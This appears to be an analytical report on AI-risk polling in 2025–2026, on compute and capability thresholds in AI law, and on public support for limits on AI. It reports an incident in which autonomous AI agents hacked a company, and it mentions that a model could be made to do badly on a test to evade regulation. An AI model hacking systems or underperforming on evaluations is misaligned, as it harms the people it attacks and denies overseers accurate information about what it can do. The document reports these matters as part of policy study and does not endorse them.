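Most of these answers became more negative, so people have grown more worried about AI. But much of the change came before September 2026, and some of it before the summer incident. Roy Morgan surveyed 3,543 Australians in early October 2025, before both. The Lowy figures are two years apart and can't be tied to any particular event.

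Answers to two of the questions changed rapidly, both before the summer of 2026. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac University that AI would reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points in less than a year. In the Pew series, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI also rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known, and then stayed between 50% and 52% for three years. These changes support Herd's claim that opinion can move quickly, but the Pew change doesn't fit Herd's explanation. ChatGPT was then a chatbot that answered questions and did nothing between them, so people didn't need to see a machine with its own persistent goals to become concerned.

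Opinion may also have changed despite the flat line, because Pew's question doesn't measure how strong the concern is. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and terrified in 2026 would have given the same answer in both years.

Concern about extinction took a different course. In April 2023, YouGov surveyed 20,810 US adults and found 46% very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The figure was 43% that November, when YouGov (2023) surveyed 1,989 adults. By the end of 2024 it had fallen to 36% in a sample of 1,110, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. The margin of error on the difference between the last two figures is about 4 points, so the 7-point fall is probably real. YouGov then found that concern rose again between March and mid-2025.

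Fear of extinction can therefore fade while general concern about AI stays high. A surge in September 2026 might fade too, and polls that stop in early October can't show whether it did. The later rise started more than a year before the 2026 warnings, which weakens the case that they alerted the public to the danger.

### The question that barely moved

Quinnipiac asked one question in both March and September 2026, before and after the summer incident and Coxon's resignation. The March release, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that a growing number of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September, 53% of Americans expected more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from March. Opinion on this question had therefore been getting worse, but it roughly levelled off during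 the months when the most alarming news arrived.

This is the best evidence against a sudden change of mind, but the question was about daily life, while Coxon warned that AI could end humanity. A respondent could become convinced that AI might kill everyone in 2034 and still expect it to help with everyday tasks, such as email, before then. The comparison would be much more informative if Quinnipiac had also asked about human survival in March.

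The YouGov question is about the relevant danger, but its headline comparison is between 2023 and 2026, so we can't tell how much of the 19-point rise among liberals came in the autumn. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if each poll included only 300 liberals, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 points.

### Who changed their minds

The difference between liberals and conservatives may help explain what people were reacting to. Both groups had access to the same AI systems and news about Hugging Face. If a new kind of machine had frightened people, conservatives should have become more worried too, unless something else was reassuring them.

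Liberals and conservatives may have reacted differently because they trust different messengers. In 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages that told people to worry about catastrophic AI risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found these messages fairly convincing and conservatives did not (*AI message testing August 2026*, 2026). The events may also have alarmed both groups at first, before Trump's dismissal of the danger reassured conservatives.

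However, Democrats were already more concerned than Republicans in YouGov's spring survey about technology, by 46% to 37%. The gap looked wider in a poll from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*. But this comparison, like the others, is weak because the two surveys used different questions.

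A commenter on Herd's essay had predicted this kind of split, with Republicans favouring faster AI development and Democrats favouring safety. Herd found the prediction plausible and worrying, because public belief in climate change had fallen while the evidence for it grew. The split is still far from complete. In Public First's poll, 60% of Trump's 2024 voters and 70% of Kamala Harris's saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. About half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

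In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of Public First's respondents thought that leaders who warned of extinction believed what they were saying, and only 26% thought the warnings were marketing. These views are compatible, just as a person may distrust a tobacco executive and still pay attention when the executive admits that cigarettes are dangerous, because the admission is bad for business.

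Coxon's warning was more credible in this respect because Coxon gave up a job. According to Axios, Amodei and others had been giving similar warnings for years without the same effect. It can be reasonable to judge a warning by who gives it, because staff at AI companies use new models weeks before the public does and see early data on models still in training. Most people can't inspect those systems themselves, so the accounts of people who have are some of the best evidence available to them.

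### A new kind of system, or the same worries

The polls give little support to the idea that people became alarmed because they had seen "real AGI". Quinnipiac's respondents were more worried about human misuse than about autonomous agents, even though agents were in the news. Similarly, Germans in the study by Brauner and colleagues rated criminal use of AI as riskier than a conscious machine. In Roy Morgan's Australian survey, about a fifth of the reasons people gave for thinking that AI solves more problems than it creates were that AI is a neutral tool. One person wrote, "AI doesn't create problems. People do."

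The forced choice exaggerates the contrast, though. People who feared both dangers had to pick one, and CBS News found that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own when they didn't have to choose. The 33% is also large for a danger that few people mentioned unprompted. In Pew's survey that February, fewer than 0.5% of adults thought first of agents when asked about AI. More people may have come to fear autonomous agents over the summer, but there is no earlier result for Quinnipiac's question to compare with.

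In Yahoo's October 2025 survey, more than half of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, while 61% thought it likely that AI would improve but "never surpass human intelligence". Since these shares add up to more than 111%, at least 11% of respondents must have given both answers. Some may have answered carelessly. Others presumably think that AI could destroy humanity without being smarter than us, for example if somebody gives it control of weapons. They could therefore see a serious danger in AI systems that fall short of AGI.

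### How the two predictions fared

Yudkowsky was right that no single event would settle the matter. The president dismissed the warnings, a quarter of the public suspected they were marketing, and answers to the repeated poll questions don't appear to show a sudden, nationwide rise in alarm. But the claim that expressing alarm would remain embarrassing looks weaker than it did in 2017. When senators from both parties and the heads of the leading AI companies express alarm in public, an ordinary person who does the same is unlikely to look foolish. Alarm became less embarrassing gradually, as warnings and worries accumulated over several years, a process neither writer described.

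Herd's prediction held up somewhat better, partly because Herd wrote only that a sudden shift was quite possible. Politicians did react remarkably quickly, but there is no clear sign of a change among the public like the one over COVID. The summer incident was close to the costly but unsuccessful mischief Herd had in mind, yet Quinnipiac found about the same balance of opinion on AI's harms and benefits as before. Herd could answer that most people never looked closely at what the agents had done, or that such a shift takes more than one incident.

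Polls about personal beliefs also don't test the main point of Yudkowsky's argument. The students in the smoky room might all have privately told a pollster that they were worried about fire. To test whether a fire alarm has gone off, researchers would have to ask people whether they think *others* are worried, and whether they would be embarrassed to raise the subject at work. If 73% of people are concerned but most of them believe hardly anyone else is, Yudkowsky's description would still be accurate.

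More voters worry about AI than treat it as a priority. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 voters around the start of June 2026. About a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results for the magazine, feared that only a crisis would change this. The discussion compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they gave little idea of how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. If AI is similar, a poll taken before a disaster will record people's opinions fairly well but predict poorly how they will vote afterwards.

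The effect of the warnings on public opinion is hard to isolate, mainly because several events happened at nearly the same time. Within a few months, Americans heard that AI agents had hacked a company, that an employee had resigned, and that executives wanted to slow AI development but the president did not. Data centres were also an issue in the midterm elections. Even a perfect poll with identical questions in August and October would show only the combined effect of these events.

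A panel survey would at least give a cleaner measure of that combined effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports two rounds of the same core questions about AI, with 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, all from a panel recruited by probability sampling. Another round after September could show whether the same people had changed their answers. To find out why, the researchers could add an experiment in which some respondents read that an autonomous agent had hacked a company and others read that a criminal had used AI to do it, with the same damage in both versions. The experiment could also vary whether the warning that followed came from a company's chief executive, an employee who had just resigned or a university professor.

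## How compute and capability thresholds draw the line

A law regulating AI has to specify which models it covers. Legislators have mostly chosen a *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which legal duties or a prohibition apply. AI companies rely more on *capability thresholds*, which require safeguards or a halt once a model has specified abilities. Researchers have also proposed *risk thresholds*, which set the highest probability of a given harm that a company or regulator will accept. Compute, capability and risk all vary by degree, so someone has to choose each cutoff.

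### Counting the operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores what it learns in numbers called parameters. To predict a token during training, a standard model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations. That makes six per parameter for every token:

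training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, from 2024, with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is almost four times the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act, but well under the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53.

Another way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at its full rated speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that speed, 10,000 of these chips would need about 20 weeks to train the Meta model, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach their rated speed. A cloud company that rents out chips can make this estimate without seeing the model or its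 training data.

People still disagree about which computation to count. After the main training run, developers train a model further, for example to follow instructions. An explanatory passage in the AI Act counts this later training, along with the computation used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, because later training usually added about 1% and many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. Their argument has weakened since 2024 because developers now use much more computation after the main run to train models to reason. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the main run and 3 × 10^24 afterwards. The model exceeds the European threshold only if the later training counts.

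### What the laws require above the line

The AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider can contest this presumption but, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), must show from the model's capabilities that the model does not present a systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

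California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they identify and manage catastrophic risks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York rules and compares them with California's.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
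| Main duties | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, maintain cybersecurity | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million dollars for a first violation |
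| Status | Enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The European duties come mainly from *Article 55* of the EU AI Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Besides compute, these laws consider a developer's revenue and how a system is used. In both American states, the duty to publish a framework applies to developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. This spares small companies, but revenue has little to do with danger, and a start-up with a very capable model and few customers would escape the duty. The AI Act has separate rules for AI used in areas such as hiring, education and credit, whatever the size of the model. A 2026 amendment postponed those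 rules to December 2027 but left the duties for the largest models on schedule, according to the National Law Review.

### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler's main argument is that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, so the law can require protection against theft while the company is still building the model. No capability test is available that early. Compute is also hard to manipulate. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could perhaps make its model do badly on a particular test without making it much less useful, but cutting the training compute would generally make the model worse.

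Training also costs more as compute increases, which keeps most small companies and universities below the thresholds. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, and a run of 10^26 would cost about $70 million.

They do not claim that compute measures danger well. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to mean more risk, but each link is loose. If each link had a correlation of 0.8, for example, and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

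Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute only as an "initial filter". Developers of models above the line would face light requirements, such as notifying the government and running tests, and the results would determine whether the models needed more demanding safeguards. Heim and Koessler compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. That number is presumably not meant to mark the point at which a platform becomes harmful.

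*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report for the governor, took a similar view before the state passed SB 53. It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as change the number.

### The case against it

Hooker (2024) objects in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but these problems appear far below either threshold. Compute also doesn't measure safety work, so if two developers use the same amount and only one trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, the law treats both models alike.

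Some of Hooker's evidence concerns the size of models, which is easy to confuse with compute. Falcon 180B, for example, performs worse than Llama 3 8B, although it has more than 22 times as many parameters. But Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion, so by the formula above, Falcon took only about five times as much compute. The comparison still shows that a model can do better with less compute, but the difference in compute is much smaller than the parameter counts suggest.

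A stronger example is the lower threshold that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the order's general threshold. Training the xTrimoPGLM model took six times as many operations as the lower threshold, but Hooker saw no sign that it or similar models were markedly riskier than earlier ones. Developers could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

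Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's criticism "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for, and much of the dispute is about that purpose. Hooker wants evidence that risk rises sharply at the chosen number, and there is none. Heim and Koessler need only a number that separates models worth checking from the many that are not. On their view, if the threshold catches a harmless biology model, its developer has to file a report and run some tests, which may be acceptable. But a filter that developers can avoid by adding unrelated data is bad even by Heim and Koessler's standard.

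### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every *h* months, then after *t* months it has fallen to

C × 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where C is the original amount. Ho and colleagues, in a 2024 study that Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) cite in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This is what each rate would do to an ability that once took 10^25 FLOP:

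| Halving time | FLOP needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.25 × 10^24 |
| 14 months | 5.5 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could match the same ability two years later with less than a third of the threshold compute. The estimate is based on models released up to 2023, so progress may now be faster or slower.

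Chips also get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If the compute needed to reach a given ability also halves every eight months, the cost of matching a 7-million-dollar training run would fall to about 450,000 dollars in two years. A compute threshold that at first covered only wealthy companies would then miss much smaller companies whose systems have the same ability.

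Training thresholds also don't count the computation a model uses while answering, which can grow if it reasons for longer or produces many answers and chooses the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this extra computation could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. The gain has limits, since a model at the level of GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times as much computation. Including this computation in a threshold would make the threshold depend on how each customer used the model, which the developer can't know in advance.

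Developers can also use a large model to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the ways to get comparable capabilities from much less training compute.

Although efficiency gains let some capable models stay below a fixed compute threshold, growing compute budgets push more models above it. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest runs go from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in 20 months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update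 the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

It isn't obvious whether to raise or lower the threshold. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. Regulators have a reason to raise it if they learn that models just above it are fairly harmless, or if there are too many for them to keep up with. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold whenever a new model matches an earlier one's performance with less compute. Hooker would instead have it adjust automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, using several measures of performance as well as compute. That would keep the number of regulated models manageable. But a rule covering the top 5% would catch the same share of models whether all of that year's models were harmless or half of them were dangerous.

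### The judgements behind a capability verdict

A capability threshold is more closely tied to danger than a compute threshold is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes capabilities as a better proxy for risk than compute, and as easier to evaluate than risk itself.

Anthropic, for example, has two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In 2026, the company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower level and judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Each yes-or-no decision depended on several judgements.

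Anthropic can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so it has to choose safer tasks that require similar skills, such as planning a defence against a crop disease. Someone must then judge how much a good result on the substitute task reveals about the ability to build a weapon. Luca Righetti points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon (discussed in Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025).

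Test results also depend on how much effort testers put in. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. A negative result after a week of simple questions is therefore much weaker evidence than one after experts have spent months trying to get the most out of the model.

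Even a clear result needs interpretation. The higher threshold depends on whether a model can replace world-leading specialists, and no calculation converts the graders' figure of 15 working days for Mythos 5.2 into specialists replaced. When Mowshowitz asks how high the number would have to go, he is asking for that conversion.

The result also depends on what the model is compared with. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise companies to distinguish "minimal" from "substantial" increases in risk by choosing an appropriate base case. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous task without AI, 2% with last year's model and 2.2% with the new one. The new model more than doubles the chance compared with no AI, but raises it by only a tenth compared with last year's model. A company that always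 compares each model with the previous one could call every increase minimal while the total increase kept growing.

Finally, the company has to decide what to do when it can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. It may apply stricter safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold but could not rule it out. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals Scholefield and colleagues also review, would go further and require developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe.

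Outsiders often can't see how companies make these judgements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

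These scores describe written frameworks, and a company may act more or less carefully than its framework promises. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But the wording matters under SB 53, because California can fine a company for violating its own framework. It is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to prevent "severe" risks if it never defined "severe". Developers above the state's compute threshold must write a framework, but they choose which capabilities would require safeguards.

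### Stating the acceptable risk directly

A risk threshold replaces words such as "severe" with a probability. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 × 10^-9 per flight-hour. If an aircraft type had one possible failure at that limit and its fleet flew 10 million hours a year, we would expect the failure about once a century.

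Risk thresholds can leave a middle category between safe and dangerous. The British nuclear industry treats a member of the public's risk of death as "unacceptable" above 1 × 10^-4 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 × 10^-6. Between these levels, which differ by a factor of 100, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that a risk threshold for AI might limit how much a system may increase the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. This makes the judgement about acceptable risk explicit, so people outside the company can debate it. A capability threshold leaves a similar judgement implicit, because a company that permits an ability also accepts whatever risk comes with it.

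The difficulty is estimating the risk. Suppose a regulator will accept an added chance of 1 in 10,000 per year that someone carries out a biological attack with a model's help. For small probabilities, the added risk is roughly

attempts per year × share of attempts in which the model helps × increase in the chance of success.

If there are two attempts a year and a tenth of them get help from the model despite its safeguards, the most it can acceptably raise the chance of success is 0.05 percentage points. If there is only one attempt every 50 years, the limit is 5 points. The acceptable capability differs a hundredfold depending on how often people make attempts, which nobody knows precisely. A threshold based on degree of capability therefore depends on how people use the model.

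Aviation regulators can check their risk estimates against decades of flights and component failures, but AI companies have no comparable record of catastrophes. A strict numerical limit on risk could also tempt a company to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. They argue that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the public bears it.

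### A trigger for scrutiny, or the point where danger begins

These thresholds usually turn a gradual quantity into a yes-or-no category. Under the AI Act, a model trained with 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk and one trained with 0.99 × 10^25 is not, although the first took only 2% more compute. The two models differ far more in legal status than in any danger they pose. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, developers make up a 2% difference in about a week.

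Heim and Koessler don't see this as an objection, because they treat crossing the line only as a reason to look more closely. But a reader can easily take the line for the point where danger begins, especially when the law calls the category "systemic risk". Even specialists sometimes drop the qualification. Scholefield and colleagues write that the AI Act "defines" models with systemic risk as those above 10^25 FLOP, when the Act only presumes this and lets the provider argue otherwise. Someone who knew only the simplified definition might reasonably conclude that experts had discovered a dangerous kind of model that starts at 10^25 FLOP. A yes-or-no record of a gradual change can make it look sudden, as with the frozen lakes.

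Models below the line aren't necessarily safe, since most of AI's harms don't depend on passing 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler themselves think most AI rules, including those against discrimination and breaches of privacy, should not depend on training compute.

Some of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, however, would use compute thresholds to prohibit models rather than to trigger scrutiny. One, by Tolga Bilge, would allow only an international laboratory to develop models above 10^23 FLOP and ban all development above 2.5 × 10^25. Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, which anyone has been able to download since July 2024, exceeds the upper limit by half.

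That model caused no catastrophe, but this doesn't show that the limit was pointless. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want a system that could halt large training runs worldwide, call compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk. They prefer it to tests of dangerous capabilities because such tests can't detect failures nobody has thought of. On this reasoning, a prohibition should begin well below the point where anyone expects disaster, as a speed limit does. But a ban on a harmless model does much more harm than a reporting requirement, so the threshold for a ban needs a better justification than the threshold for reporting.

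The AI Act's exceptions could make the purpose of its 10^25 FLOP threshold clearer if they were used. A provider might successfully contest the presumption that its model above the threshold poses a systemic risk, or the Commission might designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities.

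## What limits on AI the public supports, and how much risk it accepts

Few people outside the field could say whether 10^25 FLOP is a sensible legal threshold, and none of the polls discussed here asked about a specific amount of computation. Pollsters describe limits in everyday language, usually by naming the kind of AI system a limit would prevent or the harm it would reduce. Their results show plenty of support for limits on AI but are little help to lawmakers deciding where to set them.

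### Bans on smarter and sentient machines

In the supplementary AIMS survey of 2023, 1,099 US adults rated three proposed bans from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed who supported the bans and why.

| Proposed ban | Average rating | Agreed, among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Developing AGI "that is smarter than humans" | 4.66 | 63% |
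| Data centres "large enough to train AI systems that are smarter than humans" | 4.64 | 64% |
| Developing sentience in robots or AIs | 4.82 | 70% |

Support looks firmer in the percentages than in the averages because Pauketat and colleagues left out people who had no opinion and counted those who only "somewhat" agreed as supporters.

The data-centre ban defines its limit by the kind of AI a data centre could produce, without specifying a size, number of chips or amount of training compute. People who know nothing about data centres can answer by deciding whether they want AI to be smarter than humans, and the average rating was almost identical to the one for AGI. A legislator would still have to work out how large is "large enough", which specialists dispute and which changes as training becomes more efficient. The result therefore shows support for the purpose of a compute limit, but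 not for any particular threshold.

Sentient AI drew slightly more opposition than AI with superhuman intelligence, probably more from fear than from a wish to protect the machines. Pauketat and colleagues found that people who were more cautious about AI development tended to be less concerned about how AIs are treated. This evidence is indirect, because their measure of caution combined support for a ban on sentient AI with support for bans on AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. Some respondents may still have wanted to protect the machines. One inspiration for the questions was the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's proposal to halt work on artificial consciousness, which he feared could create suffering.

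Some of the support for all three bans may come from a habit of agreeing with survey statements. Respondents gave "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" an average rating of 4.90, and gave the same sentence with "oppose" in place of "support" an average of 3.40. Perfectly consistent answers would add up to 8, but these add up to 8.30. If the habit raises every rating equally, it adds 0.15 points to each, too little to explain the support for the bans.

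Perceived risk predicted support for the bans better than anything else Bullock and colleagues measured. They measured perceived risk by averaging each person's agreement with four statements, one about human extinction and three about harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future generations. Among people with similar demographics and levels of trust, each additional point of perceived risk was associated with about 0.6 points more support for the bans. Average agreement that AI is likely to cause extinction was 3.86, just below the midpoint, so many people apparently wanted a ban without thinking extinction was likely.

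Support for bans had almost no correlation (−0.01) with Bullock and colleagues' index of trust in government. They conclude that people with more trust in government favour regulation, but this positive link appears only in comparisons between people who trust AI and AI companies equally. People who trust the government also tend to trust AI, and trust in AI goes with less support for bans, which cancels out the positive link. Two of the three questions in the index were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, and someone can believe that they do without trusting them to do it well.

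### How the wording changes support

The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults that distinguishes between two levels of AI. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the poll alongside its own open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence (Fortune, 2025).

Respondents first read a description of "expert-level AI", autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. They later read about "superhuman AI", which significantly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the institute's summary, reports that 17% thought expert-level AI should never be developed and another 40% wanted to wait until developers could show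 it was safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, 30% opposed ever developing it and about 34% wanted to wait.

Opposition therefore grew stronger as the described system became more capable, but it didn't begin at superintelligence. Only 18% of the people who would hold back superhuman AI were neutral or favourable towards expert-level AI. Respondents may also have been objecting to autonomy, because the description of expert-level AI already included pursuing complex goals independently. The wording may have influenced opinion too. Respondents read that critics warn of "significant" risks from expert-level AI but "extreme" risks from superhuman AI, although the promised benefits also grew from "many" to "enormous".

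The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summed up the poll by saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts everyone except the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible", so it includes people who were unsure, took a middle position or would leave development to normal business processes.

When respondents rated several policies separately, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. About as many supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release, which is close to a licensing system. But the third most popular approach was regulating AI like software, which companies can generally sell without government approval. Many people seem to have supported anything that sounded like regulation, so a government can't use the 73% figure to decide which system to adopt.

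Public support for strict AI rules depends partly on the options pollsters offer. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports that 36% of 2,010 adults preferred strict rules "even if it slows innovation", 53% preferred a "balanced approach" and 5% wanted minimal rules. When pollsters asked those who chose the balanced approach which way they leaned, total support rose to 69% for strict rules and 22% for minimal rules. Both sets of figures are accurate, so campaigners on either side can quote the one that helps their case. In American polling in autumn 2026, support for a pause was similarly lower when pollsters also offered a slowdown.

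The closest evidence of public support for a compulsory test comes from a survey of 1,202 US adults in the summer of 2025. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 79% wanted AI programs that make important decisions about people, for example in hiring or healthcare, to pass a government test before use. The test would check for biased decisions, security weaknesses and breaches of regulations. It differs from the capability thresholds AI companies use because a program could fail it by doing its job badly.

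| Proposal | Source | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AGI that is smarter than humans | AIMS survey, US, 2023 | 63% of people with an opinion |
| Never develop superhuman AI | Future of Life Institute, US | 30% |
| Never develop it, or wait until it is proven safe | Future of Life Institute, US | 64% |
| Pause advanced AI immediately until it is proven safe | Future of Life Institute, US | 64% |
| Test decision-making AI before use | Program for Public Consultation, US | 79% |
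| Prohibit deepfakes in political advertisements | Program for Public Consultation, US | 80% |
| Strict rules, with a balanced option available | Safe AI Campaign, Australia | 36% |
| Strict rules, after people in the middle had to lean one way | Safe AI Campaign, Australia | 69% |

The two limits on how people use AI have the most support in the table, ahead of bans on a type of AI. The surveys used different samples and methods, so the gap of about 15 points is only suggestive. Most people would also lose nothing from a ban on deceptive political advertisements, whereas a ban on superhuman AI could mean giving up new medicines.

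### Support among people who work with AI

Few surveys have asked the public and specialists about the same limits. Among the people in the Future of Life Institute's poll who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, the highest share of any group the institute listed. An even larger share supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. They may have considered both acceptable, or answered carelessly. The institute doesn't report how many AI workers took part, and a general sample of 2,000 people would normally include few of them.

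In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of US voters agreed with the statement. A year later, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. We can't compare the signatories with either group, because researchers who disagreed didn't sign. The statement also doesn't specify any limits on AI, so someone who opposes every ban in the table could agree with it.

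In a survey of AI researchers reported in November 2026, more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, which suggests that many specialists would accept strict limits. The survey doesn't show whether they would prefer a compute threshold, a capability threshold or a ban on superintelligence.

### Whether AI is 4,000 times too risky

The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), from the University of Queensland, asked how safe AI should be, whereas polls about bans measure how much people dislike a technology. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. It also reports that expert forecasters put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than the risk from flying, and that AI experts put it 30,000 times higher.

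Noetel puts deaths on commercial flights at about 150 a year. Multiplying that by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year, and by 30,000 gives 4.5 million. Noetel compares the lower figure to five Dreamliners, which are large passenger jets, crashing every day. The comparison fits, because 600,000 deaths a year is about 1,640 a day, or about 330 per jet.

Neither Noetel's article nor the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026), which repeats the figures, sets out how a forecast becomes 600,000 deaths a year. But we can work backwards. Noetel cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. Over 75 years, 600,000 deaths a year add up to 45 million. If the chance of a catastrophe is 2%, the average catastrophe must kill

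45 million ÷ 0.02 = 2.25 billion people.

The result depends heavily on this death toll. The table keeps the chance at 2% and changes only the number of people killed:

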